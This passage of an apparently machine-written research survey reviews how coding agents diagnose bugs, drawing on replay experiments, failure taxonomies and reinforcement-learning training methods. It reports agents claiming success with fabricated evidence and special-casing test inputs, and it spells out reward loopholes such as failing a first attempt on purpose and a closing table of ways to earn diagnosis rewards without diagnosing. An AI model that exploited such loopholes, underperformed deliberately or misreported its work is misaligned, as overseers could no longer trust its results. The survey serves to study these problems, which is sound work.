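|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.2% | 96.7% | 98.8% |

This is a large change from earlier models. *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (2025) found that almost all the models it tested became less accurate after such rewrites. According to Daxerer and colleagues, those models missed 78% of the faults they had located before the rewrites. The new results also make it unlikely that the newer models only recognized programs they had memorized word for word, although they may well have known the standard solutions.

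Encouraging Luna and Qwen to run the code removed more than 60% of their remaining errors on the rewritten programs, but used about 15 to 27 times as many tokens. When running the code was optional, Qwen kept all of this gain and Luna kept most of it. The agents rarely stepped through the program in a debugger and usually just ran it on a few inputs, if they ran it at all.

These tasks are easier than ordinary debugging. Half of the faulty programs are about 13 lines or shorter, the description specifies exactly what the code should do, and the prompt states that there is exactly one fault. Finding the wrong expression in such a program nearly determines the fix. RoboDx is the opposite in most of these respects, so the two results don't contradict each other. They suggest that frontier models are very good at comparing code with a clear specification but struggle to infer hidden causes from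 behavior.

In larger projects, an agent can find the right place and still misjudge the cause. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 SWE-bench tasks that needed only a small patch but that no agent had solved. In all 12, the top agents found the file that the developers had changed, and in 10 they edited it. In 10 of the 12 tasks, the agents failed because they patched a symptom instead of its source or misjudged how far the fix should reach.

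One of these bugs was in Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, where a figure's resolution doubled each time a program saved and reloaded it. The developers fixed the bug by changing three lines in the code that saves the figure. The agent instead adjusted the resolution in four files that display it. None of the 19 agents solved this task.

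## What do recorded runs show about how agents debug?

Recorded runs suggest that coding agents often fail because they misunderstand the code or the task early and then build on that misunderstanding. In replays by Wang and colleagues, agents fixed 89% of the linked defects after a correction, which supports this explanation, but the replays had no placebo. Other replays show that it is hard to find where a run went wrong just by reading it.

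### What a trajectory contains

Wang and colleagues collected 400 trajectories, which averaged 70 steps and about 24,800 tokens of reasoning each. Every step included an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The trajectories seem ideal for studying diagnosis because the recorded reasoning often includes a possible explanation of the bug.

A plausible explanation in the record may not have produced the patch, and the reasoning can be right while the edit is wrong. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 listed a function among those it had to move to a new file, deleted it from the old file and never added it to the new one. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites work by Bouzenia and Pradel, who found mismatches between reasoning and action in only 0.5% to 4.8% of steps, though these mismatches were strongly associated with failure.

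The reasoning may also be incomplete. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) notes that detours can separate pieces of relevant evidence and that agents may leave intermediate conclusions unstated. A reader who connects the evidence may be supplying a diagnosis that the agent never made.

Researchers can use *replay* to test an explanation of a bug. They restore a recorded run up to some point, change one thing and let the agent continue. Suppose an agent working on `second_largest` writes that the list never contains repeats. If they tell the agent that the list may contain repeats and it then adds `set()`, the false claim may explain the bug. But the agent might have added `set()` anyway, so a full test also needs replays with no message and replays with an irrelevant correction.

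Restoring a run exactly is difficult. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) reran each run's recorded commands in a fresh copy of the project and dropped the run if any output or changed file differed. They restored 74% of the runs they tried.

### Checking the claims in the reasoning

Wang and colleagues ran mini-SWE-agent with four open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long tasks from real software projects. They then worked in four steps:

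1. GPT-5.6 Luna reads the reasoning and extracts every claim about the task that evidence could confirm or refute, such as how an existing function behaves.
2. A checking agent, which also uses GPT-5.6 Luna, looks for evidence in the task description, the original code and the library documentation. It doesn't see the patch or the test results.
3. For each failed run, a researcher writes an edit that makes the patch pass, which reveals its defects. The researcher then searches the reasoning for false claims that could account for them.
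4. The researchers replay the run to just before the agent submits its patch, send a message that corrects one of these claims, and ask the agent to revise the patch.

The first step produced 76,537 claims, or 191 per run. The checking agent refuted 11.2% of them, and people who reviewed a sample of these refutations confirmed 86.3%, so at least 9.6% of the claims were false. The true share could be higher because nobody searched for false claims that the checking agent had missed.

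Only 11.3% of the models' confirmed false claims referred to a wrong or nonexistent object, such as a misnamed field. Most of the others misdescribed real code or real requirements. Claims about the existing code were false 13.5% of the time, claims that a planned fix would work 14.7%, and claims about what the task required 5.5%. So the models understood the task better than the code, and diagnosis depends on understanding both.

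The number of false claims in a run is a weak predictor of whether it will succeed. Nearly all successful runs contained some, and the error rate was only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points higher in failed runs, depending on the model. Runs could succeed despite a false claim because the agent corrected itself after reading more code or running a test, or because the patch didn't depend on the claim. The newer model in each family solved more tasks than its predecessor but also made more false claims, partly because it made about twice as many claims in total.

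### Correcting a claim just before submission

In 127 of the 188 failed runs, the researchers traced at least one defect to a false claim. They linked 182 false claims to defects, about one in 26 of all the false claims in the 188 runs, and corrected each in a separate replay. They also ran one replay per run that corrected all of its linked claims at once.

| Model | Failed runs | Runs with a linked false claim | Single corrections that fixed the defect | Runs solved after all corrections |
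|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57 | 44 | 47 of 61 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36 | 24 | 34 of 34 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 56 | 32 | 41 of 47 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 39 | 27 | 40 of 40 | 3 |
| Total | 188 | 127 | 162 of 182 (89.0%) | 22 (11.7%) |

Fixing a defect rarely solved the task because many patches had other defects. In runs with a linked claim, the corresponding fixes made up an average of only 40.1% of the lines that needed to change. The tests also missed some defects. In one task, the agent had to stop ordinary forum users from creating reserved tags. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash guessed that the check should be case-sensitive, but the forum converts tags to lowercase before storing them, so a user could still create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED". The agent fixed this after the correction, but no test covered it.

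Wang and colleagues conclude that the false claims caused the defects. Their experiment does not establish this, because they did not replay the runs with an irrelevant correction or with only a request to revise. A request alone would probably have worked less well, since the revisions were small (a median of 13 lines, in patches with a median length of 101) and usually addressed the specific defect. But the researchers who selected the claims also judged whether the new patches fixed the defects.

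A more serious problem is that the correction is itself a diagnosis. An agent that is told the forum lowercases its tags learns what is wrong with its patch, and it can use that information no matter how the defect arose, much as agents used the cause chains that Smytzek and colleagues supplied before a run. A stricter test would correct the claim at the step where the agent made it and check whether the defect still appeared. Wang and colleagues decided against this because the final patches might then differ too much to compare.

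The 89.0% figure is therefore strong evidence that these models can act on a precise correction, but weaker evidence that the false claim caused the defect. The two newer models fixed the defect in all 74 of their replays, so current frontier models would probably follow such corrections too.

In the other 61 failed runs, the researchers found no false claim behind any defect. Some of these defects arose only during editing. Better diagnosis would not have prevented one of them, in which Qwen3.6 added a file by writing out the change by hand and miscounted its lines, so the submitted file was cut short.

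### Finding the point where a run fails

Shen and colleagues used replay without adding any information. They restarted failed runs from many different steps and measured how often the agent still succeeded. For each step *t*, they estimated

V(hₜ) = the probability that the agent solves the task if it continues from step *t*

where hₜ is everything that has happened up to that step. In a failed run, V starts at the agent's usual pass rate for the task and ends at 0. The loss at a step is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), and these losses add up to the pass rate. For example, suppose an agent usually solves a task 50% of the time, and V falls from 0.5 to 0.1 at step 6. That step accounts for 0.4/0.5, or 80%, of the loss.

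The researchers ran mini-SWE-agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using Qwen3.6 27B with its thinking mode off. They studied 47 failed runs on tasks the agent solved in two to six of eight tries, and used an average of 331 continuations per run. In one run on a Matplotlib task, the agent searched for files at step 6 and turned to the wrong class. Of the continuations started before that step, 9 of 32 succeeded, compared with none of the 32 started after it.

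The largest loss usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit. This suggests that the agent often goes wrong while it is still exploring the code, before it has written anything to test. In 30 of the runs, though, no single step accounted for half of the loss. The method also identified the exact step with the largest loss only 28% of the time in simulations based on the measured runs.

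In much other research, a person or a model reads a failed run and marks the first mistake. Shen and colleagues gave this task to four OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-6.1 Sol. In 66% of the 162 answers that marked a step, the agent's chance of success did not fall at that step, and only seven answers marked the step where it fell most. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A human annotator flagged far fewer successful runs, but the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten human-marked steps that were tested. The four models' results were similar on a second set of runs, with Qwen3.5 9B.

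These figures don't prove that the marked steps were harmless. The researchers tested most of them with only 16 continuations on each side, which can easily miss a ten-point drop. V also compares each step with what the agent would usually do next. If the agent misreads a function nearly every time, its chance of success is already low before it opens the file, so V barely changes when the agent makes the mistake. Someone reading the run could still be right to call the misreading the cause of the failure.

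In 30 of these runs, the researchers found a point where starting over looked better than continuing, at step 7 on average. They then ran 240 actual restarts, each limited to the steps left in the budget, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. This comparison is somewhat biased toward restarting, because the researchers chose points where continuing looked bad. When the agent restarted at the step a model had marked, the estimated success rate fell by 3 to 8 percentage points. An agent that has adopted a wrong idea may therefore do better to start over without it, but finding the right moment took hundreds of extra runs and access to the tests.

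### Changing one step in a failed web task

Luan and colleagues also used replay, but added guidance at a step that looked suspicious. They studied 536 failures from three agent frameworks, all running DeepSeek-v4 Flash. The teams of agents had to find information or change settings on websites, so the results are not direct evidence about code repair.

The system records every response from the model and from its tools. Fixed rules and a language model then pick a step to revise by looking for symptoms such as a violated instruction, a repeated action or an error that the agents ignored. During a replay, the system returns the recorded responses until it reaches that step, and the agents run live from there. The guidance they receive includes the symptom, the quoted evidence and a request to revise the step.

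| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious step, specific guidance | 1 | 20.15% |
| Random step, generic guidance | 1 | 3.73% |
| Last step, generic guidance | 1 | 1.31% |
| Full rerun without guidance | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Full rerun, asked to reflect on the failed answer | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun, with a critic's generic advice | up to 3 | 3.73% |

The random step is a useful control because it shows that replay alone repairs little. But it differs from the suspicious step in both location and guidance, so the experiment can't separate their effects, as the researchers acknowledge. They would need to test specific guidance at a random step and generic guidance at a suspicious one. The random and last steps differ only in location, and the gap between them is 20 repairs to 7.

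The comparison with full reruns involves even more differences, because the reruns discarded the earlier steps, got no evidence about what had gone wrong and had up to three attempts. The single intervention also used more model calls in total, 1,328 against 1,021 for the unguided reruns. The figure for the reruns is oddly low, because three attempts for every unrepaired failure should have produced about 1,500 reruns, each needing at least one call. Either the count is incomplete or many reruns stopped before doing any work. If they stopped early, 6.90% understates what starting over can achieve.

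Reruns can also pass without doing the task properly. One question asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. Neither the original run nor the reruns found the weather records. With two of the methods, the agent reported that it couldn't determine the answer, but in the unguided rerun it guessed 30% from general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted it. Chance affected successful runs too. When the researchers reran 54 of them three times each, 39 failed at least once, even at temperature 0.

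### What agents do after going wrong

The remaining studies tally what happened in recorded runs without replaying them, so they show what accompanies failure but can't establish its cause. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of command-line agents, labeled 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the current frontier. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people checked each one.

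By their labels, the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, in runs with a median of 27 steps. Shen and colleagues used a very different method and measured the largest losses about as early. The first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder, but the command failed without a message. The model then built a whole website in the wrong place, and the mistake became apparent only at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the project.

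In 57.9% of the failures, the agent had ignored or misread information that was available to it, and in 32.8% it lacked the necessary knowledge or skill. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was an unchecked assumption about the task or the environment. Zhao and colleagues also recorded what the agents mostly did after the point from which they never recovered:

| Main behavior | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps |
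|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could no longer change the outcome | 28% | 15% |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% |

Repairing the wrong problem is the clearest case of misdiagnosis, and it wasted the most steps. Agents that did this noticed that something was wrong but kept making plausible repairs for a cause that didn't exist. Repeating an approach is closer to the anchoring that Verma measured by comparing the text of successive attempts.

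In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one mistake. Error signals appeared in about the same share of successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Where they appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers counted responses, not from debugging skill. In failed runs, they counted only responses before the point of no recovery, which usually came before the first visible signal. The annotators also knew how each run had ended.

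### What separates successful from failed runs

Agents often change the right files but still fail to fix the bug. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared the developers' patches with those from three agents, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. On SWE-bench Lite, 73% to 81% of the failed patches changed every file that the developers had changed. On SWE-bench Verified, 59% to 67% of failed patches did so, compared with 92% to 96% of successful ones, so many failures there involved a missed file.

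Successful patches matched the developers' changes less closely when location was measured more precisely. On Verified, only 28% to 32% of successful patches changed every function that the developers had changed, though this was about twice the rate for failed patches. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 2,500 runs with newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5). The choice of function was more informative than the choice of file, which was too coarse to separate success from failure.

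Majgaonkar and colleagues also describe a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, where dividing polynomials gave a wrong answer. Two agents decided that the problem lay in how the code handled symbols. Their changes caused new errors, which they patched without questioning their original diagnosis. The third agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, suspected that the code was using the wrong kind of division. It added a check that compared the simplified expression with the original and kept the original number type if they differed. This cautious workaround showed less mathematical understanding than the developers' fix, but with a roughly correct diagnosis it was enough to solve the task.

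A long run may mean that the task is hard rather than that the agent is guessing. *Beyond Resolution Rates* examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%, but hard tasks produce both longer runs and more failures. In comparisons of different agents on the same task, successful runs were slightly longer, at 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs. Some of the extra steps may be the reading and testing that diagnosis requires.

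In the same data, agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (correlation 0.68), and so did agents that spent more of their steps on testing (0.50). These correlations come from only 19 agents, and the stronger models may both have better habits and write better patches. One agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing. The agents kept roughly the same habits whether the fix was simple or complex, so reading first may be more a fixed routine than a response to an unclear bug.

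Debugger use gets little attention in these studies. The agents that Daxerer and colleagues tested usually ran the code on a few inputs. This can still test a hypothesis if the agent picks an input that would distinguish one possible cause from another, but counts of reads, edits and test runs don't show whether it did.

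## Can training reward diagnosis rather than another guess?

Training can teach a model to use error messages, but the usual reward is for a final program that passes the tests, so a lucky new attempt gets the same reward as a repair based on diagnosis. The best evidence that models can learn to use error messages comes from Llama models that Meta trained on execution feedback. They repaired fewer programs when the feedback came from an unrelated problem, so they were using its content. Similar training made other models follow false feedback more often. All the models trained in these experiments are far less capable than today's best models.

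### Two policies with the same reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is the *reward*, and the model's way of choosing answers is its *policy*.

Suppose two policies each solve half of their tasks on the first attempt and get one retry on the rest. One, the resampler, ignores the feedback and writes a new program, which passes half the time. The other, the diagnoser, reads the feedback and always finds and corrects the fault in half of its failed programs, but never in the other half.

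| Measure | Resampler | Diagnoser |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved by the second attempt | 75% | 75% |
| Average improvement from first to second attempt | 25 points | 25 points |
| Average pass rate of eight retries of the same failed program | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that at least one of those eight retries passes | 99.6% | 50% |
| Retries that pass with feedback from another program | 50% | 0% |

If the reward is 1 for passing at the end, both policies average 0.75, so training doesn't favor the diagnoser. Adding a bonus for improvement doesn't distinguish them either. Rewarding at least one success in eight retries favors the resampler, because its guesses vary. Only the last row shows which policy depends on the feedback.

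If the diagnoser corrected 60% of its failures instead of 50%, the ordinary reward would favor it. Rewarding the final result can therefore teach diagnosis where diagnosis works better than guessing. But a higher score after training doesn't show whether the model learned to diagnose or to guess.

### SCoRe's bonus for improvement

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, studied correction without any feedback. After the model answers, it receives a fixed instruction saying that there might be an error and to correct any it finds. Their method, SCoRe, addresses a problem they call behavior collapse. A model can earn the full reward in training either by improving a weak first attempt or by getting the first attempt right and leaving it alone. Ordinary training led to the second habit. Both attempts got better, but the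 gap between them didn't grow, and the model often kept its first answer.

SCoRe trains in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalizes the model for changing how it writes first attempts. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement:

total reward = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* sets the size of the bonus. (The full objective also has a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.) With *α* = 2, the four possible outcomes earn:

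| First attempt | Second attempt | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval. Both models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Test | Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
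|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH | Imitating pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| MATH | SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval | None | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval | Imitating pairs of wrong and right answers | 56.1% | 54.3% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| HumanEval | SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On MATH, the change in accuracy from first to second attempt improved by 15.6 points, but 14.4 of those came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The model corrected hardly any more wrong answers than before. The code result is better evidence of repair, since 7.3 of the 9.2 points came from additional corrections. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model found its errors or had just become more willing to write a different program.

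For mathematics, Kumar and colleagues compared correction with fresh attempts, using 32 answers per problem and a majority vote in both cases. Sampling 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 and correcting each one once raised it by 10.5 points. They report no such comparison for code.

The bonus also has a loophole. Failing on purpose and then passing earns 3, while passing twice earns 2. Failing first earns more whenever *α* is above 1, which is the range the researchers recommend. A model that exploited this would look like an excellent self-corrector, even though it could have passed the first time.

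There is little sign that this happened. On MATH, first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus, while the bonus raised second-attempt accuracy from 62.6% to 64.4%. On HumanEval, SCoRe lowered first-attempt accuracy by 1.3 points, or about two problems. The penalty for drifting from the original model probably helped. A more capable model with longer training might still learn to exploit the loophole.

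### RLEF's training on execution feedback

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models on CodeContests, a collection of programming contest problems. The model had up to three attempts at each problem. If an attempt failed a public test, the model received either the failing input with the expected and observed outputs, or the error message.

The reward was 1 if the final program passed every public and private test and −1 if it failed any. Each response without valid code lowered the reward by 0.2, and training again penalized drifting from the original model. Without the private tests, a model could earn the reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback into its program.

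The table compares three independent attempts with a repair loop of up to three attempts, so both have a budget of three responses. In both cases, one program counts as the final answer.

| Model and benchmark | Before training: independent | Before: repair | After training: independent | After: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, CodeContests | 11.8% | 10.5% | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 70B, CodeContests | 26.2% | 27.4% | 30.3% | 40.1% |
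| 8B, HumanEval+ | 65.3% | 63.9% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| 70B, HumanEval+ | 73.2% | 75.0% | 78.6% | 80.4% |
| 8B, MBPP+ | 58.3% | 60.5% | 57.0% | 63.1% |
| 70B, MBPP+ | 66.9% | 70.2% | 67.6% | 72.2% |

On contest problems, repair scored about the same as independent attempts before training and 6 to 10 points higher afterward. The advantage was smaller on the other benchmarks, and training didn't change it for the 70B model on HumanEval+. These runs used a temperature of 0.2, which favors repair because it makes independent attempts similar to each other. But the trained models also did better with repair at a temperature of 1.0 and with larger budgets, and a limit of five turns worked best.

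Some of the improvement comes from something other than learning to repair. Training the 70B model on single attempts only raised its score in the repair loop from 27.5% to 32.9%, compared with 40.1% after full training. The untrained models also often returned the same program despite the feedback, while the trained ones made larger changes. Being less tied to its previous program would raise a model's score even if it had learned nothing about reading errors.

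### The test with unrelated feedback

To test whether the trained models used the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with feedback from a different problem, which they produced by running a wrong solution on that problem's tests. The loop still stopped when the model's program passed the public tests for the original problem, so the change affected only the content of the feedback. They ran each of the 282 validation and test problems 20 times.

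With unrelated feedback, the trained models corrected far fewer of their errors. The chance that a single run solved the problem fell, and the drop was larger when more turns were allowed. The chance that at least one of ten runs solved it fell only slightly. The researchers conclude that without useful feedback, the models resort to writing different programs, some of which happen to be right. The trained models could therefore both repair and resample, and an ordinary pass rate would not have distinguished the two.

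This is the most direct evidence that a model trained on final results can use the content of an error message, but it has two weaknesses. Feedback about another problem can mislead a model as well as leave it uninformed, for example by giving it expected outputs in the wrong format, so some of the drop may be harm from the false content. A comparison with a bare failure notice would have separated these two effects. The researchers also ran this test only on the trained models, so it doesn't measure how much of their ability to use feedback came from training.

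Another experiment helps with the second weakness. The researchers trained the 8B model again without feedback, giving it only a request to retry. It reached 10.9% on the CodeContests test set, compared with 16.0% for the model trained with feedback and 10.5% for the untrained model. Nearly the whole gain on this set depended on the feedback. But the version without feedback also kept going after a program passed the public tests, so the model could replace a right answer with a wrong one, which may account for some of the difference.

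More feedback helped only a little. When the trained models could see up to eight failures from a set of 20 tests, the 70B model's score on the validation problems rose from 37.5% to 40.4%. The 8B model gained 0.9 points on the validation problems but lost 1.6 on the test problems.

### µCode's premise leaves diagnosis out

Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, start from the premise that a model can write a correct program in one step from any state. However bad the earlier attempts are, the next one can be right. They call this *one-step recoverability*. If *R*(*x*, *y*) is 1 when program *y* solves problem *x* and 0 when it doesn't, then the most a wrong program can cost is

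*R*(*x*, *y*) − max *R*(*x*, *y*′) = 0 − 1 = −1

where the maximum is over all possible programs *y*′. The loss doesn't build up over several turns, so training can reward each attempt separately.

It also follows that the best possible policy depends only on the problem, not on earlier attempts. A perfect programmer would not need the failed program or its error message. Real models are far from perfect and may benefit from earlier attempts, but the premise gives no reason to train them for diagnosis.

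The training method, µCode, repeats three steps:

1. The model attempts each problem in a repair loop, and the researchers collect all its programs.
2. A second model, the verifier, learns from the test results to score programs, and picks the best one for each problem.
3. The first model learns to write that program after every recorded history for the problem.

In the third step, every failed attempt at the same problem gets the same target. For `second_largest`, a program that counted repeated values would get the same target as one that crashed on a negative number. The model may still learn something about how errors relate to corrections, but the training doesn't require it to.

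Jain and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 374 MBPP problems. With up to three attempts per problem, the results were mixed. The 8B model rose from 58.9% to 62.3% on MBPP but fell from 60.4% to 57.9% on HumanEval. The 1B model fell 1.0 point on MBPP and rose 6.1 points on HumanEval. The single-turn baselines had only one attempt, so the comparison doesn't show whether three fresh attempts would have done as well.

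### MURPHY's credit for useful failures

A failed program can be worth writing if its error message leads to a correct program, and *MURPHY* (2025) rewards the model for writing such failed programs. It extends GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the main set-up, the model writes eight programs for a task. For each one that fails, it sees the program with its test results and writes eight corrections.

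The method then passes credit back from the corrections to the failed program. It has two rules for this:

maximum rule: credit = max(own score, best correction's score)

mean rule: credit = (own score + *γ* × average score of the corrections) / 2

The score is the share of tests passed, and *γ* sets how much later attempts count. Suppose a program passes 20% of its tests, one correction passes all of them and another passes 40%. The maximum rule gives the failed program a credit of 1. The mean rule with *γ* = 1 gives it (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45, where 0.7 is the mean score of the two corrections.

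If each of *k* corrections passes with probability *p*, the maximum rule gives a program that fails every test an average credit of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, counting only full passes. This is also the chance that at least one of *k* repeated guesses passes. The rule therefore credits a failed program whenever a later correction passes, even if the failure didn't help produce that correction. In the two-policy example, nearly all the resampler's failures would earn full credit, compared with half of the diagnoser's.

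The maximum rule also removes the incentive to get the first attempt right, because a failed program with one successful correction earns as much as a program that passes immediately. The mean rule avoids this problem because a program that fails every test can earn at most 0.5.

Despite this, the maximum rule did better in the experiments. The table shows OLMo-2 7B, an open model, after training on 1,000 problems.

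| Benchmark | Rule | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Maximum | 45.5% | 52.2% |
| HumanEval | Mean | 37.4% | 41.9% |
| MBPP | Maximum | 29.3% | 39.7% |
| MBPP | Mean | 27.9% | 34.4% |

On HumanEval, 8.1 of the 10.4 points separating the two rules were present on the first attempt, before the model had seen any feedback. On MBPP, most of the difference came from the retries. With Qwen3 1.7B, the rules differed by only about a point after three attempts. The results also show no sign that the maximum rule led models to write deliberately weak first attempts.

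With up to three attempts, *MURPHY* scored as much as 6.2 points higher than the best competing training method on these benchmarks. The main comparisons give every method the same number of repair rounds, but they don't include placebo feedback or fresh attempts with the same amount of compute, so they can't show whether the models learned to diagnose errors.

To save computing time, MURPHY can drop the groups of corrections whose scores vary least. This would remove all of the diagnoser's groups, because the eight corrections in each either all pass or all fail, and keep the resampler's mixed groups. Dropping uniform groups makes sense for GRPO, which learns from differences within a group, but it concentrates training on faults that the model fixes only some of the time and stops reinforcing the corrections it makes reliably.

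During MURPHY's training, the feedback also comes from the tests that set the reward. *Beyond Binary* (2026), which rewards partial success, describes a similar loop in which one set of tests provides the feedback and determines when to stop. A model in such a loop can earn reward by writing special cases for the tests, which RLEF guards against with private tests. MURPHY's final evaluation uses hidden tests, so its reported gains don't come from such special cases.

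### Training can make models follow false feedback

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same premise as µCode. It records runs of up to three attempts, keeps those with at least one correct program, and cuts them into partial runs. The model then learns to write only the next program, and its reward is the share of hidden tests that program passes. This training raised the LiveCodeBench score after eight turns from 22.7% to 31.7% for DeepSeek's R1-Distill 8B and from 32.3% to 38.5% for Qwen3 8B.

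The largest gains came on problems the model could already sometimes solve. On problems where 25% to 50% of the recorded runs contained a correct program, one version of Qwen3 improved from 30.1% to 57.4%. Where fewer than 25% did, it improved from 2.1% to 7.9%. This could mean that the training mostly made the model more consistent, although problems in the middle range also leave the most room for improvement. The evaluation did not include a comparison with fresh attempts using the same amount of compute.

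The more informative experiment gave models false feedback. The researchers took 184 problems and swapped the expected outputs of two public tests in each, so that a correct program would fail both. The other tests stayed the same, and the model saw one failed test per turn. The researchers counted the turns in which a model changed its program to suit a false test. GPT-5 classified these changes, and its classifications matched the researchers' on 47 of 50 examples.

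| Model | Untrained | After training | After training that included false feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

These are raw counts, so they can rise because a model writes more correct programs and has more to break. That can't explain Qwen3's nearly fourfold increase, because its pass rate on the full problem set improved by only about a fifth. The training evidently made the model more responsive to feedback, including feedback that contradicted the task.

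About half of the trained Qwen3's changes were special cases for the input in the message. The number of such changes rose from 73 to 435 with training. The reward came from hidden tests, which don't penalize a special case when the expected output is correct, because the special case does no harm on other inputs.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two frontier models in 2025, also solved fewer problems after seeing false tests. Sonnet got steadily worse over the turns, although it improved steadily with true feedback. GPT-5 tended to change its program to fit the latest message, then change it back when the next message was true. Both models often followed the feedback without checking it against the task, as did the models that debugged with their own faulty tests.

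Chen and colleagues then added false feedback to the training data but still based the reward on the true hidden tests. After this training, Qwen3 changed its code to suit false tests 85 times, down from 855. On the problems with swapped outputs, its pass rate rose by 2.8 points over eight turns to 50.5%, while the pass rate of the version without this training fell from 47.0% to 41.4%.

The new model may have learned to check feedback against the task, or just to trust all feedback less. Its score on LiveCodeBench fell slightly, which the researchers attribute to greater caution about feedback on hard problems. Comparing true feedback with a bare notice before and after this training would help separate the two explanations.

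### Training on mismatched errors

A placebo can also go into the training data. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The first learned from 1,964 examples that each paired a task and a failed program with the program's actual errors. The second learned from the same examples, but with the errors shuffled so that no errors matched the task they were paired with. The examples came from 236 tasks that were not in the evaluation. Both versions trained for 491 steps with the same settings.

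İşcan tested them and the original model on 40 hard tasks with four attempts each. The first two attempts had no feedback. If both failed, the model saw one of its failed programs and the true errors on the last two attempts.

| Training | Tasks solved, of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| True errors | 8 |
| Mismatched errors | 10 |

Training on the true errors gave no advantage. The version trained on them and the original model each solved four tasks that the other didn't. Compared with the version trained on mismatched errors, it solved one task that the other missed and missed three that the other solved.

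The experiment is too small to show that the content of training errors doesn't matter, and İşcan does not draw that conclusion. The models solved 26 tasks across the three conditions, 20 of them in the first two attempts, before they had seen any errors. Only six solutions came from attempts with feedback, which leaves almost nothing to compare. A solution only had to pass the public tests to count. Both versions fitted their training examples almost perfectly, so they may have memorized them. A larger model with more varied data might learn more.

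The design is worth repeating with reinforcement learning. If a model trained with true feedback repairs code no better than one trained with mismatched feedback, its improvement must come from something other than the feedback's content, such as practice at writing code. RLEF's version without feedback partly tests this, but it also changed the condition for ending the loop.

### Rewards for the diagnosis itself

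None of the methods above scores the location of an edit or the cause the model identifies. Trainers could reward these directly, but a model could earn either reward without diagnosing anything.

| What earns the reward | How to earn it without a diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Naming the faulty line | Pick the most unusual line, or list many lines |
| Naming the cause from a list | Pick the most common cause in the training data |
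| A critique that leads to a successful repair | Write the whole solution into the critique |
| A small edit | Make a tiny irrelevant change, or special-case the failing input |
| Success that depends on true feedback | Fail on purpose when the feedback looks false |

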